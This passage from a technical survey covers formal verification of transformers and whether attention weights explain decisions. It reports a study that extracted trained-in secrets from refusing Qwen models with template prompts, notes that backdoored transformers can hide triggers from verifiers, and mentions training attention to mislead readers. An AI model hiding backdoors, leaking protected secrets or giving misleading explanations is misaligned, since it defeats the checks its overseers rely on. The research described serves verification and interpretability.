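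*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) covers the theoretical setting closest to an actual language model. The problem is to decide whether any prompt up to a fixed length makes a model reveal a secret. One leaking prompt proves that the model can leak, but in general no comparably short proof shows that no prompt leaks, unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

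Certification is easier for some types of attention. For a model with a single head that reads the whole prompt and chooses between two outputs, the paper gives an efficient algorithm. As in the fixed-query method above, it multiplies out the softmax's denominator so that each token contributes separately. With two heads, multiplying out both denominators produces products of contributions from different tokens. Certification is then co-NP-complete, which is as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution. For a fixed number of heads in one layer, an efficient approximation is still possible if the gap between the two outputs isn't tiny. But two layers with one head each can again encode maximum cut, even with a reasonable gap and no feed-forward layers.

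The efficient algorithm also works when the final head is preceded by local layers, which mix a few neighbouring tokens. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of tokens that each position depends on, with the vocabulary size as the base. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two tokens have 2.5 billion possible combinations. The algorithm is therefore efficient as the prompt gets longer with a fixed vocabulary, but it may still be impractical for a language model.

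### What this implies for deployed models

The undecidability results do not apply directly to deployed models, which have a maximum input length and finite precision. GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024 tokens, so it has about $10^{4800}$ possible inputs, and a program could in principle try them all. The enormous texts in Bergsträßer and colleagues' proof are too long for any model's input. These theorems rule out a method that works for inputs of every length, but a guarantee for one product does not need such a method.

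NP-hardness is more relevant because it applies even when inputs are short. But it concerns whole families of models, whose weights can encode any network or puzzle, so it doesn't show that a particular trained model is a difficult case. There is some evidence that trained heads are not. For GPT-2 heads with a varying query and a one per cent perturbation, Ataei's efficient certificate gave a bound that exceeded the worst output found, with a median gap of about ten per cent of the output's range. For a fixed query, repeated hill-climbing found the exact worst case in every setting where Ataei checked it against the exact answer, although the fixed-query problem is easy anyway. Both tests cover only one head at a time.

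A developer could also deliberately train a model that is difficult to verify. Feng and Stiller cite earlier work on transformers with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a secret input triggers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can find the trigger. A verifier that does well on honestly trained models may therefore fail on one whose developer wanted to hide something, where a guarantee would be especially useful.

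The theorems also don't rule out sound but incomplete methods. Such a method can certify many models quickly if it is allowed to return no answer for others. The hardness results don't determine how often it will return no answer.

Another way to avoid the hardness is to check every input in a small set. Feng and Stiller trained two Qwen models to memorise invented secrets and refuse to reveal them, then ran 4,096 template prompts for each of 48 combinations of model and secret. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt got the model to reveal the secret. Testing a random 256 of the prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 per cent of those 30 combinations, mostly because very few prompts caused a leak. Checking every prompt was feasible because the templates had only four slots with eight options each. Twenty such slots would produce too many prompts to run, so a guarantee would have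 to come from a bound computed from the model's weights.

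## Methods that compute guaranteed bounds, and how far they reach

Verifiers compute bounds from a model's weights by replacing each operation with a simpler one whose possible results include all those of the real operation. If a property holds for the simplified model, it also holds for the real one, but if it fails for the simplified model, the real one may still have it. Most research on verifying transformers is therefore about tightening the bounds without making them much slower to compute.

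Interval arithmetic is the simplest such method. It records only the lowest and highest possible values of each number and treats the numbers as if they could vary independently. For example, if an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the model multiplies it by itself, the true range of the result is $[0, 1]$. Interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$, because it allows one factor to be −1 while the other is 1. Attention contains many products of this kind, since one word can affect the query, the key and the value.

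### Linear bound propagation

A verifier can track some of these connections by storing two linear functions of the input for each number in the network, one that never exceeds the number and one that never falls below it. For the difference $x - x$, intervals give $[-2, 2]$, while the linear functions cancel and give exactly 0.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended this method, known as CROWN, from feed-forward networks to attention. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method for verifying transformers. They considered two-label text classifiers and let the vectors of chosen words move within balls of radius $\varepsilon$ while the other words stayed fixed.

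Linear layers are easy to bound, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The verifier only has to swap the upper and lower bounds wherever a weight is negative. Attention needs four more steps, which the two-token example from the previous section can illustrate. One token has a score and a value of 0, and the other has a score of $t$ and a value of $2 - t$, where $t$ lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible output is 1.

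The first step bounds the products of query and key entries that make up a score. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, Shi and colleagues use the planes

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

The lower plane comes from multiplying out $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, and the upper one from $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$. For $x$ times $x$ on $[-1, 1]$, the lower plane is $-2x - 1$, which falls to −3 at $x = 1$. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter lower bound of −1, so it helps to compute both bounds and keep the tighter one. In the two-token example, the score is already linear in $t$, so this step loses no precision.

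The next two steps are the exponential and the division in the softmax. The exponential curves upwards, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The second token's weight is $1/(1 + e^{-t})$. By the tangent at zero, $e^{-t}$ is at least $1 - t$, so the denominator is at least $2 - t$. Shi and colleagues treat division as multiplication by a reciprocal, which also curves upwards and can be bounded in the same way. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restates their formulas, which give an upper bound of $0.731 + 0.269t$ on the weight. At $t = 1$ this bound is 1, although the true weight is 0.731.

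The last step multiplies the weights by the values, which again requires bounding planes. The weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731 and the value between 1 and 3. An upper plane for their product is three times the weight plus 0.269 times the value, minus 0.807. Substituting the bound on the weight and the value $2 - t$ gives $1.924 + 0.538t$, which is at most 2.46. Each step is sound, but the errors accumulate, so this bound is looser than the 2.19 obtained by multiplying the two intervals. The true maximum is 1.

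For a whole model, the verifier continues until it has a linear lower bound on the margin between the two labels. That bound is easy to minimise over a ball. If the margin is at least $2 + 3x_1 - 4x_2$ and $(x_1, x_2)$ can be any vector of length up to $\varepsilon$, the bound's minimum is $2 - 5\varepsilon$, because the coefficients $(3, -4)$ have length 5. The label is certified for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.4.

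CROWN bounds each value in the network by substituting backwards to the input. In attention, every position depends on every other, so CROWN would have to track all positions at once. Shi and colleagues instead carry the bounds forward through the attention layers, as functions of the perturbed words alone. This divides the computation in the backward part by the length of the text, and they report that the bounds stay about as tight.

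They also found that the certified bounds reflected how important each word was to the sentiment of a sentence. But a word can have a small certified radius either because the model is sensitive to it or because the bound is loose, so a small radius alone doesn't show that the word matters to the model. Ataei makes the general point that a weak certificate can't be distinguished from a fragile model unless one knows how far the bound can be from the true value.

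### Zonotopes

Zonotopes are another way to track which numbers vary together. The verifier writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. If $x = e_1$ and $y = 2 + 0.5e_1$, the $e_1$ terms cancel in $y - 0.5x$, so the verifier can compute that the result is exactly 2.

Multiplying two such expressions produces squares and products of noise terms, which are not linear, so the verifier has to replace them with new noise terms. If $x = e_1$, for example, $e_1^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier can write $x^2$ as $0.5 + 0.5e_2$, which gives the exact range. But $e_2$ is not linked to $e_1$, so if the model later computes $x^2 - x$, the zonotope gives a range of $[-1, 2]$ instead of the true $[-0.25, 2]$.

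Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). Wei and colleagues describe two improvements this work made to the treatment of the softmax. The first writes each weight as 1 divided by a sum of exponentials of score differences, which removes a multiplication that Shi and colleagues' version needs. The second requires the weights to add up to one. For example, if three tokens have scores that can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each token's weight can reach 0.576. Without the second requirement, a verifier would allow all three weights to reach 0.576 together, for a total of 1.73.

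### Curved bounds on the softmax

Wei and colleagues replace the straight lines with curves. Their upper bounds are concave and their lower bounds convex, so a standard optimisation program can still find the best bound reliably. One version keeps the separate exponential and reciprocal steps but doesn't replace every curve with a line. Another bounds the logarithm of the weight, which is a simpler function of the scores, and then converts the result back to a bound on the weight. The table shows their bounds on the second token's weight in the two-token example at $t = 0$, where the true weight is 0.5.

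| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.353 | 0.731 |
| Curved, exponential and reciprocal | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| Curved, logarithm | 0.443 | 0.556 |

They prove that the upper bounds always come in this order, and that the lower bounds do when there are two tokens. With more tokens, the logarithmic lower bound is sometimes worse than the other curved one, although their experiments suggest this is uncommon. The disadvantage of curved bounds is that the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem, because it can't simply substitute one curve into another through many layers as it can with linear functions.

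### Vertex-Softmax

All of these methods first bound the softmax and then use the result in the weighted sum. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi instead handle the two steps together. Given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each token, their Vertex-Softmax algorithm finds the exact minimum of the weighted average.

Suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each exponential lies between 1 and 2.718. By the sorting result in the previous section, the minimum occurs when the low-coefficient tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. This leaves four cases to compare.

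| Tokens with a score of 1 | Weighted sum of exponentials | Sum of exponentials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Coefficient 0 | 3 | 4.718 | **0.636** |
| Coefficients 0 and 1 | 4.718 | 6.437 | 0.733 |
| All | 8.155 | 8.155 | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636. Bounding each weight separately gives only 0.466, because each weight can be as small as 0.155 and the tokens with coefficients 1 and 2 then contribute $0.155 + 0.311$. But those weights would leave 0.689 for the first token, whose weight can't exceed 0.576. Requiring the weights to add up to one raises the bound to 0.579, with weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. This combination is also impossible, because the first token reaches 0.576 only when the other two have their lowest scores, which gives each of them a weight of 0.212.

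The full verifier, Vertex-CROWN, gets the score intervals and coefficients from linear bound propagation, solves the softmax problem for each query position and adds the results. The table shows the share of correctly classified test images it certified for small transformers that classify handwritten digits.

| Classifier | $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
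| Zeros and ones, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Zeros and ones, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Zeros and ones, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The method is also fast. In selected small experiments, it took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that searches for the best slopes of its linear bounds, and branch and bound repeatedly divides the problem into smaller ones.

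Vertex-CROWN ignores any connection between a token's score and its value, so it would do no better than interval arithmetic in the two-token example, and ordinary bound propagation can sometimes give tighter bounds. For models with a feed-forward layer after the attention layer, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore compute both bounds and use the tighter one. On images of clothing at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this raised the certified share of all test images, including misclassified ones, from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent.

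They also tested artificial attention problems with different numbers of tokens, again at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0 per cent of trials with four tokens, 5.3 per cent with eight, 0.7 per cent with 16 and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds explain only part of this decline. Between four tokens and 128, the gap between the average certified bound and the average margin under the best attack grew from 0.46 to 0.54, but the margin under attack also fell from about 0.25 to 0.01, which left much less robustness to certify.

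### Two planes for each product

Improving the softmax step does not help with the products, for which Shi and colleagues always use the same one of two equally valid planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, May 2026) presents a method, BuFFeT, that uses both planes.

For $x$ times $x$ on $[-1, 1]$, the two lower planes are $-2x - 1$ and $2x - 1$. Each falls to −3 at one end of the interval, but the higher of the two never falls below −1. Taking the higher plane at every point would be ideal, but it would make the bound piecewise linear, and the number of pieces would grow exponentially over the following operations.

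BuFFeT avoids this with the function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged. The lower of two upper planes $A$ and $B$ satisfies

$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B) \;\le\; A - \alpha\,(A - B), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The right-hand side is a single plane for each choice of $\alpha$. It is $A$ at $\alpha = 0$, $B$ at $\alpha = 1$, and a mixture of the two in between. Researchers have long studied how to choose such slopes for ReLU networks, and BuFFeT reuses two of their methods. One picks a plane with a simple rule based on the range of $A - B$. The other searches for good slopes by gradient descent and stops as soon as the property is certified.

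Mixing the two lower planes for $x$ times $x$ equally gives a lower bound of −1 instead of −3. The mixture can't give 0, because the planes also hold for the product of two different numbers in the same range, which can be negative. In the two-token example, the two upper planes give upper bounds of 2.46 and 1.92, and the best mixture gives 1.68.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers with 140 verification tasks each. They report clearly tighter results than Shi and colleagues' 2020 method on most tasks, though BuFFeT took some extra computing time. Since they compared it only with that method, it's unclear how much BuFFeT adds to newer verifiers that also optimise their bounds.

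### Branch and bound

If a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the range of some number into parts and bound each part separately. The worst of these bounds holds for the whole range. For $x$ times $x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, one split at zero is enough, because interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, $[0, 1]$, on both halves.

In the two-token example, interval arithmetic alone gets close to the true maximum of 1 if the range of $t$ is cut finely enough:

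| Equal parts | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.13 |

After the first cut, the error halves each time the number of parts doubles. This works well when only one number varies, but if 20 vary independently, cutting each range once produces over a million combinations, and even a small colour image has 3,072 inputs. Practical tools combine cutting with linear bound propagation, cut ranges inside the network as well as at the input, and stop cutting a part once they have certified it.

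Until 2023, the leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, could split only the inputs of ReLU functions. Its developers then extended splitting to general nonlinear operations (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*), which include the exponentials and products in attention. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so one split removes its error completely, and a finite number of splits settles any claim about a ReLU network. Curves and products never become exactly linear, so splitting only reduces their error. The developers of PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and supports transformers, describe it as complete for ReLU-based networks but don't make that claim for transformers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

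### A certificate for one whole head

Ataei's conic certificate treats an attention head as a single optimisation problem. It handles products by adding variables. For $x$ times $x$, it introduces a number $Y$ that stands for the square and requires the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & Y \end{pmatrix}$$

to be positive semidefinite, which here means that $Y \ge x^2$. It also multiplies out known constraints. From $(1 - x)(1 + x) \ge 0$ it gets $Y \le 1$. Together these give the exact range $[0, 1]$ without any cuts. For a whole head, a larger matrix contains stand-ins for the products of all the varying numbers. The stand-ins don't have to equal the true products, so the result is generally a bound rather than the exact worst case, which would be NP-hard to find.

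For the softmax, the certificate uses the logarithm $t_j$ of each attention weight $a_j$. It represents the lower bound $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly with an exponential cone constraint. For the upper bound, it uses the straight line joining the endpoints of the curve over the interval for $t_j$. This line exceeds the curve by at most $a_j^{\max} w_j^2 / 8$, where $a_j^{\max}$ is the largest possible weight and $w_j$ is the width of the interval. If the weight is at most 0.5 and the width is 0.4, the error is at most 0.01. Halving the perturbation roughly halves the width, which cuts this error to about a quarter.

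Ataei proves that the error of the whole certificate also shrinks with the square of the perturbation. The output's range shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation, so the certificate becomes nearly exact for small perturbations. Interval bounds, however, overestimate the worst case by a fixed fraction of the output's range, however small the perturbation is. No one had established either behaviour for the linear and zonotope verifiers of transformers.

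However, Ataei does prove that any method that bounds one operation at a time has a certain unavoidable loss. The score shows why. Suppose the query changes by a vector $u$ and the key by a vector $v$, each with 64 entries and a length of at most $r$. Part of the resulting change in the score, before scaling, is

$$u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_{64} v_{64} .$$

This sum can never exceed $r^2$, but any single product in it can reach $r^2$ if the whole length of both $u$ and $v$ lies in that entry. A verifier that bounds the 64 products separately has to add their maxima, which gives $64r^2$. Choosing better slopes can't fix this, because each product can reach its own maximum. Only a method that considers the products together can account for the limited length they share.

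On GPT-2 small, the conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei also examined whole blocks, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward layer. In these blocks, CROWN's looseness followed the excess predicted by the theory and was only slightly larger. This suggests that most of the looseness comes from treating operations separately, at least in the part that linear functions can't capture.

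The certificate is practical for GPT-2 partly because a head uses each vector of 768 numbers only through its 64-column matrices, so Ataei can discard the directions that these matrices map to zero without affecting the result. Each combination of head, query position and output direction still requires its own optimisation problem. Certifying the whole model would require combining these bounds with bounds on the normalisation and the feed-forward layers. Adding up separately computed maxima for the heads would bring back the loss that the certificate avoids.

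### Vision transformers in the verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost and set a time limit for each task. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it doesn't reach a conclusion.

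The competition has included a vision-transformer benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, since 2023. It consists of two classifiers of small colour photographs, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and divides each 32-by-32-pixel image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16. Both have three attention heads and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. The property to verify is that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, a single brightness step.

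The team made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses stored constants instead of statistics of the current input, so it acts as a linear layer. The replacement removes one of the operations that are hard to bound. Because of these changes, a proof for these networks doesn't apply to a standard vision transformer.

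The 200 tasks, 100 for each network, are also a selected sample. The team removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample and images that a basic CROWN-like method could already certify. They set a 100-second limit for each remaining task. The share of tasks that a tool solves therefore measures progress on moderately difficult cases and is weak evidence of how robust the networks are overall.

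Filtering out counterexamples also means that a faulty verifier that reports every image as robust could do very well on the benchmark, because few known cases would contradict it. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team discovered a similar problem in the competition version of Marabou, the tool that finished second overall. Marabou was unsound on the vision transformers because an optimisation program it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

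*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) used the same two networks and 200 tasks. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. At least 91 of the 209 unsolved tasks came from other benchmarks, so it must have solved at least 82 of the 200 vision-transformer tasks. Participation has grown more clearly than model size. Two of the seven tools attempted this benchmark in 2023. In 2026, the developers of eight of the 13 tools listed it or a set of benchmarks that included it.

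The competition still relies mostly on agreement between tools to check reports that a property holds. In 2026 the organisers tightened their check on counterexamples, so a counterexample outside the permitted inputs no longer counts. They hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

### The largest models certified so far

The vision transformers are tiny even by the standards of 2019, when GPT-2 small had about 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many. However, parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. The same competition includes a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

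Another benchmark in the 2026 competition comes closer to large attention models. Its eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. Each network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from it. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best tools proved it in 8 of 21 tasks and found counterexamples in 12. Only five input numbers can vary, which makes branch and bound far more practical than when 3,072 colour values can vary. The totals don't show how many of the eight proofs involved a transformer, so they don't establish that anyone has certified an attention model with 68 million parameters.

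A third benchmark covers safety filters, including one for medical questions to chatbots. A transformer converts each sentence into a vector, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies the vector. The verifiers check only this small network, which has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, so the benchmark does not certify a language model. The benchmark's designers built each input set by rewording a sentence, running the rewordings through the transformer and drawing a box around the resulting vectors. A proof covers everything in the box, but another rewording of the same sentence could produce a vector outside it.

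The largest attention model with an end-to-end certificate is probably TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT and one of the ten sentiment classifiers in the BuFFeT experiments. The certificate guarantees that the predicted sentiment of one sentence stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by no more than a given distance. Larger models may be certified soon, as Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a preprint from September 2026 that works towards verifying large GPT models with zonotopes.

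## Whether attention weights explain a decision

Most transformers are still too large to certify, so engineers often try to understand a model's decision instead. Attention weights are the easiest place to start, because the model computes them for every input and a heat map of them over a text is easy to read. The argument for treating that heat map as an explanation has two premises:

1. The attention weights determine how much a head reads from each position.
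2. The more a head reads from a position, the more the word there matters to the decision.

The words with the largest attention weights show why a model decided as it did if the weights measure how much the model draws from each word, and if the words it draws from more matter more to the decision. Nobody disputes the first premise for a single head, because the head's output is by definition an average with those weights. The second premise is disputed, and it also assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word there.

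An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative because the review mentions a running time, and running times happened to be common in the negative reviews it was trained on. A heat map that highlights the word "waste" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would highlight "90 minutes", which is less convincing but is what an engineer looking for faults needs to see.

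### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in recurrent networks with a single attention layer. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, the attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. The tasks were seven kinds of binary text classification, answering questions about short stories and news articles, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights to produce different predictions.

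They also used the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes as a word's input changes, and leave-one-out, which is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Task | LSTM: weights and gradient | LSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Averaging model: weights and gradient |
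|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball (the others were about hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records of patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records of chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Story questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means that they agree on about 54 per cent. The averaging model replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Its correlations are much higher, which suggests that the LSTM lowers them by mixing information from other words into each word's vector before attention is applied.

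Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither the gradient nor the leave-one-out measure is a ground truth. A long text also contains many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise should have lowered the averaging model's correlations too, and the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the attention weights.

In the second part of the study, the researchers changed only the attention weights, after the LSTM had run. For one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the model's output by only 0.006. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. The original weights for that review highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts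 in every dataset. The clearest exception was the records that the model classified as diabetic. In those records a few words are strong evidence, and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

### Removing the tokens with the most weight

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer affect the model's decision. This is a weaker requirement than explaining the whole decision. The models sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

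Removing the vector with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But it changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14 per cent of documents, even though the models in this test usually attended to ten sentences or fewer. One reason may be that a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

The researchers then removed vectors in order of weight until the class changed, and compared this with other orders. Some of these models attended to individual words, often hundreds of them, and the researchers often had to remove a large share before the class changed. Ordering the vectors by gradient worked better than ordering them by weight. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many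 documents as the weight order did.

A short calculation shows how a large weight can have little effect. Suppose a token has weight $\alpha$ and value $v$, and the other tokens' values have the average $u$ once their weights add up to one. Then

$$\text{output} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)u, \qquad \text{change on removal} = \alpha\,(v - u).$$

In the worked example from the first section, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the values were 1, 0 and −1. Removing the first token changes the output by 0.84. If the values were 1, 0.9 and 0.95, removing it would change the output by only 0.06, although its weight is the same. Serrano and Smith suspect that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words across many vectors, which would make the removed token's value $v$ similar to $u$, the weighted average of the remaining values.

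Their results for models without an encoder fit this explanation. Removing far fewer vectors changed the class, and the weights ranked the vectors about as well as the gradients or better. However, these models were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than their recurrent counterparts.

### Whether the alternative weights were a fair test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that the weights correlate poorly with other measures, but object to the experiments with alternative weights. Training adjusts the LSTM and the attention layer together, but Jain and Wallace replaced the attention layer's output with numbers it might never produce, chosen separately for every text. A film review averages 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to keep a single output number unchanged, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter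 also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

That last point is convincing for plausible explanations, of which there can be several, but weaker for faithful ones. If the prediction stays the same when the weight moves from "waste" to "was", the large weight on "waste" was not necessary for the prediction, even if the attention layer could not have produced the alternative weights.

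They proposed four checks and ran the first on six of the original classification tasks. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms; higher is better.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word model, equal weights | Word-by-word model, its own weights | Word-by-word model, the LSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
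| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |

As a first check, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with equal weights on all words. This barely changed performance on the two news tasks, so shuffling the weights there couldn't show much about explanation, and they left those tasks out of the later checks. One of them, classifying text as baseball or hockey, had produced some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study. Learned weights improved performance most on the diabetes task, where Jain and Wallace had also found that the weights behaved most sensibly.

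Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. On sentences from film reviews, the weights barely differed between runs. On patient records without diabetes, they differed a great deal, so the very different alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less remarkable. This variation is also a reason for caution when reading heat maps, since two models trained in the same way could highlight different parts of the same patient's record.

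For the third check, they froze the LSTM's attention weights and gave them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On all four remaining tasks, the simpler model did better with these weights than with weights it had learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't establish that they are faithful, because a doctor's list of relevant words might also help the simpler model without showing how the LSTM reached its decision. The fourth check showed that developers can train a model so that its attention weights mislead a reader while its predictions barely change. On three of the four tasks, however, such weights were less useful to the simpler model than the LSTM's own.

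The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they too advise against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

### A weight is only half of a contribution

None of these experiments used a transformer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that large weights can be misleading even within a single transformer head. The head multiplies each weight $\alpha_j$ by a vector $f(x_j)$, the token's value multiplied by the output matrix, and adds up the results. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, five times as long. The researchers therefore measured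 the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the separator that marks the end of a passage. They confirmed this but found that these tokens contribute little to the output, because the heads that give them large weights also make their vectors short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for punctuation and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Attention sinks in newer language models also combine large weights with short vectors.

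BERT also discounts common words in a way that its attention weights don't show. The rarer a word was in the training text, the longer its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

Bahdanau and colleagues reported in 2014 that the attention weights in their translation system showed which words correspond. Several researchers later found that the weights in transformer translation systems are a noisy guide to this. Kobayashi and colleagues partly restored the earlier result in a German-to-English system. They extracted more accurate word pairs by multiplying each vector by its attention weight and using the length of the product instead of the weight alone.

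But a vector's length doesn't show its direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector can point in a direction that the later layers don't use. The weights can also influence later layers in ways neither measure captures. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the pattern of weights can itself carry information. Suppose a head attends to the comma in positive reviews and to the full stop in negative ones. Later layers can predict the right label from which of the two vectors they receive, although neither punctuation mark expresses an opinion.

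### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights, but simple algebra shows that they must exist for a long input to a transformer head. In the worked example, where the values are 1, 0 and −1, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an output of 0.575, and so do the weights 0.765, 0.045 and 0.190. Taking weight from the middle token and giving half to each of the others does not change the output, so the middle token's weight could be anything from almost zero to nearly 0.425.

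Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that if a text has $n$ tokens and a head's values have length $d_v$, one position's attention weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without affecting the head's output. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so a text of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions.

They proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called what remains effective attention. In the example, this leaves 0.2875, 0 and −0.2875, which give the same output of 0.575. The middle token gets zero because its value is zero, and the last token gets a negative number because it lowers the output. In BERT, effective attention is the same as the ordinary weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, but the two differ more as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator in the middle layers are mostly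 absent from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' result.

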